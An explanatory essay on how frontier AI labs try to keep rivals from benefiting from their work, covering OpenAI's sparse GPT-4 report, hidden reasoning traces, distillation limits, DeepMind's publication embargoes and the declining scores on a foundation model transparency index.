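# How frontier AI labs try to keep rivals from benefiting from their results

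## What rivals learn from a lab's results and what a lab can withhold

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The field used to be fairly open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Frontier labs now publish less. They report how well a new model performs but say little about how they made it. They also hide the model's written reasoning, forbid customers to train competing models on its replies, and restrict who may use it and how much.

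These measures are partly meant to slow down rivals. The lab that first shows a capability is the leader, and a lab that then tries to match it is a follower. The lag is the time between the first public model to reach a level of performance and the follower's first model to reach it. A measure is effective as a defence against rivals to the extent that it lengthens the lag.

### How a lab builds a model

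A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and computer code, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, because it only continues the text it receives.

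Labs then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. When the tasks are hard and the score depends on the final answer, models come to write long stretches of working before answering, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. This working is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought.

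The training recipe is the architecture, data, algorithms and settings from which someone could rebuild the model. A company that releases an open-weight model lets anyone download its parameters but may still withhold the recipe.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Most outsiders reach a frontier model through an API, a paid interface that lets their software send prompts and receive replies, and they can use those replies as training examples. A reply that includes the reasoning trace is much better training material than a bare answer, because the second model can imitate each step of the reasoning as well as the result.

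### Four benefits to a rival

A released model can help a rival in four ways, and each protective measure affects only some of them.

*Proof of feasibility* is the knowledge, gained from a demonstration alone, that a capability can be achieved. A lab considering an expensive line of research has to worry that it will fail completely. Once a competitor's model publicly demonstrates the capability, that worry mostly goes away, and the lab can learn of the demonstration just by reading the news.

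*Hints about direction* reduce the number of approaches a rival has to try. If a new model's benchmark scores jump in mathematics and programming but barely change in essay writing, a rival might guess that the lab used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Scaling plots, which are graphs of performance against computing power, suggest where to spend money. Slow, expensive replies suggest that the model writes a lot before it answers.

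The *training recipe* would save a follower most of the search. *Outputs to train on* differ because a follower can use them without understanding how the leader achieved its results.

| Measure | What it acts on | What a follower keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Silence about methods in technical reports | The recipe, and some hints if the lab also omits scaling plots | Proof of feasibility, benchmark scores, outputs |
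| Hidden or summarised reasoning traces | The most useful outputs, and some hints about method | Proof of feasibility, benchmark scores, final answers |
| Contract terms against training rival models | Outputs, if the follower obeys or fears a lawsuit | Proof of feasibility, hints |
| Account bans, regional blocks and rate limits | Outputs, by customer and by quantity | Proof of feasibility, hints, whatever outputs still get through |

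OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which gave results without methods, is an example of silence. OpenAI's o1 is the best-known early case of hidden traces. Proof of feasibility appears in every row of the right-hand column. A lab can withhold that proof only by keeping the model itself secret and giving up the revenue from it. Once the model is public, no restriction on it can take the proof back.

### A simple model of the lag

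Suppose a follower needs time *d* to decide that a goal is worth pursuing, then time *s* to find a method, then time *b* to build the model. If the follower hears nothing from the leader and begins when the leader finishes, it takes

*d* + *s* + *b*

to catch up. Let *d* be 12 months, *s* 6 months and *b* 6 months, so that the total is 24. An announcement with no technical detail removes *d*, and the follower needs 12 months. Full publication of the recipe removes *s* as well, which leaves the 6 months of building. Withholding the recipe while announcing the result therefore gains the leader at most *s*, or 6 months. The announcement has already given away twice that.

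These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If every lab in the field already expects a capability to arrive, *d* is close to zero and the announcement reveals little. The stages also overlap. A follower that had done four months of the search before the announcement has two months left, and the leader's silence can delay it by at most those two months. But a good recipe also spares the follower some failed training runs, so the delay from withholding it is capped at *s* only if failed runs count as part of the search.

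Outputs can shorten both *s* and *b*. Suppose access to the leader's replies halves each of them. A follower without the recipe then needs 3 + 3 = 6 months, the same as it would have needed with the recipe but no outputs. Publishing the recipe would cut this lag to 3 months, so keeping it secret is worth only 3 months. Secrecy about methods is therefore worth less when outputs are easy to get, which is one reason for a lab that stops publishing to worry about its API too.

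### Evidence from older industries

Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. If development takes longer than 18 months, a rival can learn of the project before launch, so part of *d* may already be gone by then.

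A rival that knows how a product works still has to develop its own version. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield's review of the field, describes a study in which he and his colleagues examined this step for 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the time and cost of imitation for the other 14. Although the imitators knew that the product existed and in most cases could buy one, imitation took on average about 70% as long as the original innovation and cost about 65% as much. The study timed imitation from the start of the imitator's applied research, so the 70% excludes *d* and compares the follower's *s* + *b* with the leader's.

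Individual products varied widely around the average. For about half of them, the ratio of imitation time to innovation time was either below 0.40 or above 1.00. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because rivals could not easily acquire the know-how the innovator had gained from years of work on related products. Two of the unpatented products also provide a little direct evidence on secrecy. The firms judged that patenting them would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because they would have had to disclose what they were successfully keeping secret.

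*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a much broader survey, in which 650 research managers in 130 lines of business rated ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Secrecy averaged 4.31 for new production processes and 3.57 for new products. Lead time, the advantage of being first, scored higher, at 5.11 for processes and 5.41 for products. Patents against duplication scored 3.52 and 4.33. Levin and colleagues explained that secrecy is weak for products because a firm wants customers to have the product, and some of them will take it apart.

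A language model involves both a process and a product. The lab can keep the training process secret because it happens in-house, but anyone with an account can study the product, which is the model's replies. Secrecy therefore probably protects the training recipe better than the model's behaviour.

The managers also rated the ways firms learn about a rival's new products. Independent research scored highest, at 5.00, followed by reverse engineering at 4.83 and licensing at 4.62. Hiring the innovator's research staff scored 4.08, and publications and technical meetings 4.07. If AI is similar, a lab that stops publishing blocks only one of the less effective ways for rivals to learn about its work.

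In 89 of 129 lines of business, managers typically said a competitor would need one to three years to duplicate a major unpatented product. In 25 lines, they typically said a year or less. For an ordinary unpatented product, the typical answer was a year or less in 85 lines. Managers mostly thought only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. Duplication times had almost no correlation with how highly managers rated lead time. Levin and colleagues found this sensible, since being first can be profitable even when copying is quick. Even a lag of a few months may therefore be valuable.

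Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh (2000) reported a later survey of 1,478 American manufacturing research laboratories, carried out in 1994. Respondents rated secrecy as more effective than those in the earlier survey had. They said it was effective for roughly half of their product innovations, about the same as lead time, while they said patents were effective for roughly a third.

These survey results are an imperfect guide to AI labs. The ratings are managers' opinions on a scale with no fixed reference point, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Levin's sample also left out firms without publicly traded securities, so it underrepresents start-ups. More importantly, manufacturers of pumps or pesticides don't sell their products through an API, and there is no reason to expect their lags, in months or years, to carry over to AI. The ranking of mechanisms seems more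 likely to carry over than the lags.

Neither survey isolates the effect of publishing. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan come somewhat closer in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which uses citations to trace how ideas spread through the American economy. Between firms, the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The shorter lag for science is consistent with publication speeding the spread of ideas, but science and technology differ in other ways, and a firm can cite an idea without being able to match a product based on it. Firms do seem to act as if publication helps their competitors. In *Back to Basics*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2019) examined 800,000 scientific publications by 4,090 American firms between 1980 and 2015 and found that firms published less when rivals used their research, a precedent for AI labs' retreat from publication.

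### Openness and the closeness of the race

Bostrom worried that openness would make competition closer near the arrival of very advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers then end up near the front, and the leader's margin shrinks.

Bostrom thought a small lead was dangerous because it leaves no room for caution. He imagined a lab that has finished the rest of its system but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. In a tight race, taking those months would lose the lab its lead, perhaps to someone less careful. Using a safety method that makes the system slower would also lose it the lead. With the invented figures above, six months of safety work would use up the entire lead of a lab that publishes its recipe, but only half the 12-month lead of a lab that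 withholds it. This argument for secrecy does not depend on profit, but it holds only if secrecy gains the leader those extra months and the leader spends them on safety.

Bostrom considered the other side too. A leader with a large margin might also monopolise the benefits of AI, and he thought one firm or small group was more likely to get far ahead through a secret algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power. He also doubted that openness would eliminate the advantage of being first. Copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort even when the idea is openly available, so its originator has a period of effective monopoly. In the simple model that period is *b*, and the leader has it even if it withholds nothing.

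Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit researchers, who like to work where they can publish because publications build their reputation with future employers. Bostrom suspected that this matters most to the most talented young researchers. He also counted the movement of staff and interns among the important ways ideas spread. A lab that forbids publication may therefore lose some of the people who know how it got its results, and they can take much of that knowledge to a competitor.

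## OpenAI's GPT-4 report of 2023, which gave results without methods

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It was clearly stronger than any other language model the public could use, and it could read images as well as text. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long but has only a few sentences on how OpenAI built the model. GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. OpenAI pretrained it on public and licensed data, then adjusted it using human ratings of its replies. The company withheld the other details of the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the computing power (compute) used in training, the construction of the dataset and the training method.

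Three years earlier OpenAI had been much more forthcoming. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and gives the number of layers, batch size and learning rate of each. The largest has 96 layers and trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a collection of linked web pages, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. OpenAI also named the type of chip it used and disclosed a bug in the filter meant to keep test questions out of the training data. It kept GPT-3's parameters private and sold access through an API, but another lab could learn from the paper roughly what to build.

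### What a rival could still learn

GPT-4's exam results got a lot of attention. It scored around the top 10% of human test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, compared with 70.7% for the best earlier language model under the same conditions.

OpenAI also disclosed that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance in advance. It trained much smaller models by the same method and measured their loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It then fitted the curve

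*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. The constant *b* is negative, so more compute means less loss, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used. OpenAI fitted the curve to runs with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. A similar method, using runs with up to a thousandth of the compute, predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems. This second prediction was patchier. It left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

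OpenAI's disclosure that cheap training runs could forecast the result of a huge one made it easier for rivals to approve huge runs of their own. But OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see the shape of the curve without learning how much compute GPT-4 had used.

In an appendix, OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of the exams before it was fine-tuned with human ratings and 74.0% afterward. A rival could infer that the exam results came from pretraining, and that fine-tuning alone would not reproduce them.

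### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI said it withheld GPT-4's methods because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, told reporters that competition mattered more. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview Vincent published in The Verge the day after the launch, Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to make and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was not yet as salient a reason but would become one as models grew capable of more harm. He gave Kahn (2023) a similar answer in Fortune's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, saying that the main aim was to stop commercial rivals from quickly replicating the achievement.

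When OpenAI started in 2015, it promised to "freely collaborate" with others. When Vincent asked what had changed, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that AI would eventually become so powerful that giving it away would make no sense. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), recorded that April, he granted that open models prevent a concentration of power and that current capabilities were not that high. By his own account, safety does little to explain why OpenAI withheld the methods behind GPT-4 in particular.

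Some critics suspected that OpenAI also wanted to avoid lawsuits over its training data. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing companies that had trained image generators on their work, and a list of training data could help future plaintiffs. Sutskever told Vincent that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether the data excluded pirated material. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained that users who didn't know what was in the data could not tell where the model was likely to fail. Sutskever agreed that outside study of models has merit and said that OpenAI gave some research institutions access.

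OpenAI also had a less commercial worry about rivals. In the system card, the part of the document about risks, it discussed the danger that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race and erode safety standards. It had finished training the model in August 2022 and spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before the launch. Bostrom's argument for secrecy depends on a leader using its extra time in roughly this way. During those months OpenAI also kept GPT-4's abilities from the public, so it was withholding proof that such a model was possible as well as the methods for building one.

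OpenAI asked expert forecasters what would reduce the acceleration. They recommended waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. The company launched without the extra delay and publicised a bar exam result in the top 10%. It noted that quiet publicity has a limited effect when people can easily try a new capability.

### How GPT-3 spread

The forecasters' concern about publicity fits what had happened after GPT-3. Ben Cottier studied this in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, finished in December 2022, using case studies of nine models and conversations with about 30 experts. DeepMind was the first to produce a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. EleutherAI, an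 independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but only reached 20 billion parameters.

OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. Cottier later said that OPT-175B probably should not have counted as a successful replication. If so, full replication took longer than 23 months, even though researchers had a detailed paper to work from.

The main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was compute, followed by expertise in training large models. Cottier was 85% confident that the only organisations to build one in the first two years were machine-learning companies with more than $10 million, sometimes working with universities or governments. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped followers most, followed by sponsored compute and free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips,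 but in Cottier's view they had not realised how useful such models were or how predictable the gains from scale were. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling, anyone else would have taken another six months to discover either, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

The technical details seem to have been worth less. Rethink Priorities estimated that knowing all of a GPT-3-like model's settings, such as the learning rate, was worth 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. That is about half a million dollars for Meta's project, which used an estimated $6 million of compute in total. Copying GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI perhaps a month.

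Cottier's numbers suggest that OpenAI gained almost nothing by withholding the same details for GPT-4, but I don't think the evidence is strong enough to conclude that.

Many of the numbers are rough guesses. Cottier also found that a lack of insights was not a serious bottleneck, partly because most insights had become public. A follower might be in a worse position when a lab discloses nothing about the architecture, the data or the method.

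### Details that came out anyway

OpenAI's staff revealed a little about how GPT-4 was trained. Ryan Lowe, who co-led its alignment team, told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT users had helped refine GPT-4, and that OpenAI had used GPT-4 itself to write simulated conversations for further training. Ten days after the launch, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters.

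In June 2023, the entrepreneur George Hotz said that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight experts, or sub-networks, of 220 billion parameters each, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). In a mixture of experts, a small network sends each token to only a few of the experts, so the model can be very large without using all its parameters for every token. In July, the analysts Patel and Wong sold subscribers a fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), which quickly leaked. According to that account, GPT-4 had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, was trained on 13 trillion tokens and cost about $63 million to train. At that price, a test run with a ten-thousandth of the compute would cost about $6,300.

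Hotz's figures multiply to a total of 1.76 trillion parameters, and the analysts' to 1.78 trillion. Both may come from the same rumour, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, and OpenAI confirmed neither. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the AI software project PyTorch, replied to Hotz that he might have heard the same and that such information gets passed around. Well-connected rivals may therefore have known before the public did. The idea of mixtures of experts was also nearly 30 years old, and Google had already built language models with it.

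Patel and Wong argued that OpenAI kept the architecture secret because others could replicate it. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and at least five other companies to match GPT-4 soon. They thought OpenAI's lasting advantages were its engineers, its many users and its head start on the next model.

### The "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, took the more radical view that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, or lasting defence against competitors, and that free models built by outsiders would overtake both. His memo circulated inside Google in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and Patel and Ahmad (2023) made it public a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

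Sernau pointed to what happened after the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in early March. Within about two weeks, outsiders had run it on a laptop and turned it into chatbots. They used a technique called LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of changing all the model's parameters and cost around $100 each time. In one comparison, people preferred one of these chatbots, Koala, to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau argued that thousands of people building on each other's work would explore more ideas than any one lab, and that few customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

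The memo's best argument against secrecy was that Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies. Sernau assumed that those companies therefore knew everything Google knew. Hiring was also one of the ways companies learned about rivals' technology in Levin's survey, and a lab can't prevent it by ceasing to publish.

The evidence about chatbots was weaker. The comparisons were with ChatGPT, whose free version ran on GPT-3.5, and casual conversation is a poor test of how well a model does difficult work. The outsiders had also started from a model that Meta had paid to pretrain. Vicuna, one of the memo's main examples, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. So Sernau had shown that people could cheaply imitate an older chatbot when they had a capable base model and sometimes the chatbot's outputs. Nobody had yet matched GPT-4 this way. Patel and Ahmad said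 they disagreed with the memo, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

### How long GPT-4 took to match

GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU is a convenient yardstick because almost every lab reports the benchmark. In the standard version, the model sees five example questions with answers before each new question. These are the scores the four companies announced for their first models at about GPT-4's level:

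| Model | Public release | MMLU with five examples | Time after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra | 8 February 2024 | 83.7% | 11 months |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 86.8% | just under 12 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 87.3% | 16 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 87.1% | 21 months |

Whether Google had matched GPT-4 by December 2023 depends on the test procedure. When it announced Gemini Ultra that month, nine months after GPT-4, it emphasised a score of 90.0% from a procedure that samples 32 chains of reasoning for each question. GPT-4 scored 87.3% under that procedure, but Gemini Ultra scored lower than GPT-4 under the standard one. Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 more clearly. In late March 2024 it also narrowly passed OpenAI's best version of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between replies from two unnamed models.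 The lag was therefore about a year on this very different measure too.

Scale and know-how held rivals back. In his memo, Sernau had described outsiders achieving things in weeks, but the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 arrived 16 months later, and Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train it.

Rivals seem to have taken as long or longer to match GPT-3. DeepMind had Gopher after seven months but didn't publish it until December 2021, about 18 months after GPT-3. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs had released a model of similar size and ability in August 2021, after 14 months. Researchers could request the parameters of OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3, whereas those of Llama 3.1 were available 16 months after GPT-4. Rivals thus matched GPT-4 in public somewhat faster than GPT-3, although OpenAI had described GPT-3 in detail and GPT-4 hardly at all.

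This doesn't show that secrecy was useless, because so much else had changed. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 had brought in far more money and more competitors, and with more labs trying, one is likely to succeed sooner. But GPT-4 cost more to train, about five times as much as GPT-3 if the leaked figure and Cottier's $12 million estimate are both right. Chips do keep improving while a follower works, and Rethink Priorities estimated that Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost a seventh of GPT-3's, largely for this reason. By March 2023, few large labs still needed convincing that bigger language models were worth building, so in the simple model of the lag, *d* was close to zero for GPT-4, though it had been long for GPT-3.

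OpenAI withheld the same information from all four followers, yet they took between 11 and 21 months to catch up. Differences in compute, money, staff and priorities are more likely than secrecy to explain that ten-month spread. Secrecy could still account for part of the first 11 months, but even a lab that knew the full method would have had to obtain chips, pretrain a model and refine it, and OpenAI itself had spent six months working on GPT-4 after training it. A few months seems a reasonable guess for how long the missing information delayed the leading followers, though it is hard to be precise because some of them had begun work on their models before GPT-4 came out.

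Anthropic finished within a month of Google despite having much less money. Several of its founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before leaving to start the company in 2021. They left too early to learn how GPT-4 was made, but they already knew how to train a large language model.

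## Google DeepMind's delays on publication and the wider decline in disclosure

Google stopped describing its methods after OpenAI had overtaken it, whereas OpenAI did so while it was ahead. Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a meeting in February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Dean told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, they could share a paper only after Google had turned the work into a product. The Washington Post learned this from two people with knowledge of the meeting, according to Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

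Later that year Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, its London lab, and the rules became stricter. The Financial Times described them on 1 April 2025 after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, as Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relayed. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit or results that made its Gemini model look bad beside other models.

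DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. One compared Gemini's abilities unfavorably with GPT-4's. Another revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and DeepMind may have blocked it to avoid looking combative, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*. Neither paper seems likely to have helped a rival build a better model. DeepMind was mostly protecting its reputation and its relations with OpenAI.

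ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that DeepMind acknowledged its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research, publishing hundreds of papers a year. The company argued that researchers waste less effort if they know early what they can publish. It also said that it gives other companies time to fix security flaws before it publishes them, which would explain delaying the ChatGPT paper but not refusing to publish it.

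### What the transformer paper gave away

A current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The best known of these papers is *Attention Is All You Need*, which eight Google researchers posted in June 2017. Most language models at the time were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary of the text so far. Details from early in a long passage tend to fade from that summary, and training is slow because each step depends on the previous one.

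A transformer has no running summary. It computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies each query with every key to get a score for how relevant each token is to each other token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*n*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *n* is the length of each key. The softmax function converts the comparisons between queries and keys into weights. In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", a trained model might give "cat" a large weight when it processes "it". Chips can make all these comparisons at once, so a lab can train a much larger model in the same time. Google's bigger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat all earlier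 systems at translating English into German.

"Attention Is All You Need", Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer, described the model in almost enough detail to reproduce it, including layer sizes and training settings, and Google also released code. A year later, OpenAI announced its first GPT model, which was a transformer.

ChatGPT came out more than five years after the transformer paper, and Google had the transformer for all of that time. If Google had embargoed the paper for six months, OpenAI might have finished its first GPT model in late 2018 instead of mid-2018. That probably would not have changed who launched the first popular chatbot. Cottier's explanation was that Google had not realised how useful large language models were, which an embargo would not have fixed.

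Other researchers might also have found something similar to Google's transformer. A group in Montreal had introduced attention for translation in 2014, as an addition to recurrent networks. Facebook researchers posted a fast translation model with no recurrence a month before Google's paper.

Google also benefited from its openness. OpenAI used the transformer, which Google had published, to build GPT-3 and then published a detailed paper about the model. Seven months later, DeepMind had a better one.

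### How much a six-month delay can gain

An embargo on a paper hides more than OpenAI hid by withholding the details of GPT-4, because everyone could see that GPT-4 existed. If DeepMind uses an unpublished training technique in Gemini, rivals see a better score but may not know that there is a new technique to look for, so they have no proof that it is feasible.

The embargo ends early, in effect, if a rival finds the same idea. Suppose that rivals are equally likely to find it in any month and would take *m* months on average. The gain is six months or the time to rediscovery, whichever is shorter, and its average is

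*m*(1 − e^(−6/*m*))

months. If *m* is 24, the embargo gains Google 5.3 months on average. If *m* is 6, it gains 3.8 months, and there is a 63% chance that a rival gets there before the embargo ends. If *m* is 3, it gains only 2.6 months. These values of *m* are invented, but the pattern holds generally: an embargo gains least on the problems that many labs are working on, which are also the problems where Google has most reason to worry about competitors.

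Some techniques do stay secret for a long time. By 1974 IBM's cryptographers knew of differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by tracking how small changes to the input alter the output. They used it to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with a public design, but kept the technique secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published their own discovery of it in 1990, 16 years later. Few people outside governments were working on ciphers in the 1970s, so *m* was large.

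Followers have been much quicker in AI. DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher, and by then AI21 Labs had already released a similar model. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins and other molecules fit together, is an even closer parallel because the delay was six months. DeepMind published a paper on it in May 2024 but did not release the code until November. By September, about four months after the paper, Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had both released their own versions. The paper had described the method in detail, so this case is better evidence about withholding code than about withholding an idea.

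Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as the original AlphaFold so readily under the new rules (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Biologists had used AlphaFold for work unrelated to competition between chatbots. A rule that covers only "strategic" generative AI papers might exempt some similar projects, depending on how broadly managers interpret "strategic".

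ITdaily also reported that some scientists gave the rules as their direct reason for leaving Google, and that one told the Financial Times a ban on publishing is "a career killer". Bostrom had predicted this recruitment problem.

Departures continued in June 2026, when Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), employees attributed the exits to poaching, frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich when a rival went public. They didn't mention the publication rules, so the departures are poor evidence against the embargo, but they do show that researchers can take a lot of knowledge to a rival even when the company doesn't publish it.

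Google's results since 2025 don't settle whether the policy works. Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's strongest released model had fallen behind those of several companies, including one or two Chinese labs. Engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected coding. An embargo may delay competitors who want to copy Google's ideas, but it doesn't affect those who are ahead because they worked on something else.

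### Measuring disclosure

Paper counts are a poor measure of openness, because a lab could publish as many papers as before, on subjects like medicine or weather, while withholding the few that would help someone build a better language model. Sifted reported that DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, before the embargo, and the lab still published hundreds of papers a year in 2025. These figures measure different things, so they can't show a trend.

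*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

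The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and the French company Mistral 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* noted that Meta fell from 60 to 31.

The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced the old indicators in 2025, making several harder to satisfy. The team also added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score. The 2024 average was high partly because companies could submit reports for the first time that year, and they used them to reveal new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

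Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs, one of the most open in the index, disclosed how much computing power it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Of the six companies that Wan and colleagues scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects the models have. The first two are part of how a model is trained. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some evidence that data is especially worth hiding. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on fairly easy questions. At the largest scale they tried,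 better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods. Frontier models use vastly more compute, so the ratio may differ for them. If it is similar, a lab can describe its architecture in full and still withhold the more valuable information.

Companies were more willing to publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, usually in a system card or model card. Rivals learn little from these results about how to build a model, so publishing them does a company little commercial harm. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can make comparisons between labs misleading, because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without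 being more capable.

Labs have also published safety documents late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was coming, but Google had still not published it a week later, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the Gemini delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*).

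### Openness among Chinese labs

Chinese labs have released much more about how their models work. DeepSeek's report on V3, from December 2024, gives the model's parameter count (671 billion), the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion) and the chip-hours used in training (roughly 2.8 million). It describes the architecture closely enough for others to reuse, and the Beijing lab Moonshot did so in Kimi K2, released seven months later with an architecture much like V3's. To train K2, Moonshot adapted Muon, an algorithm that independent researchers had made public. It fixed an instability that appeared at large scale and published the fix.

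Google's researchers used to take part in this kind of exchange. A lab that is behind has good reasons to continue it, because the leader is more likely to know its methods already, and a detailed report attracts engineers and convinces customers that the model is good.

DeepSeek and Alibaba nevertheless scored poorly on the transparency index. Wan and colleagues grouped them with Meta as influential but relatively opaque developers of open-weight models, with an average score of 30. A company can release a model's parameters and a long technical report while saying little about where its data came from or how people use the model. DeepSeek's V3 report, for example, gives much more detail about chips than about data.

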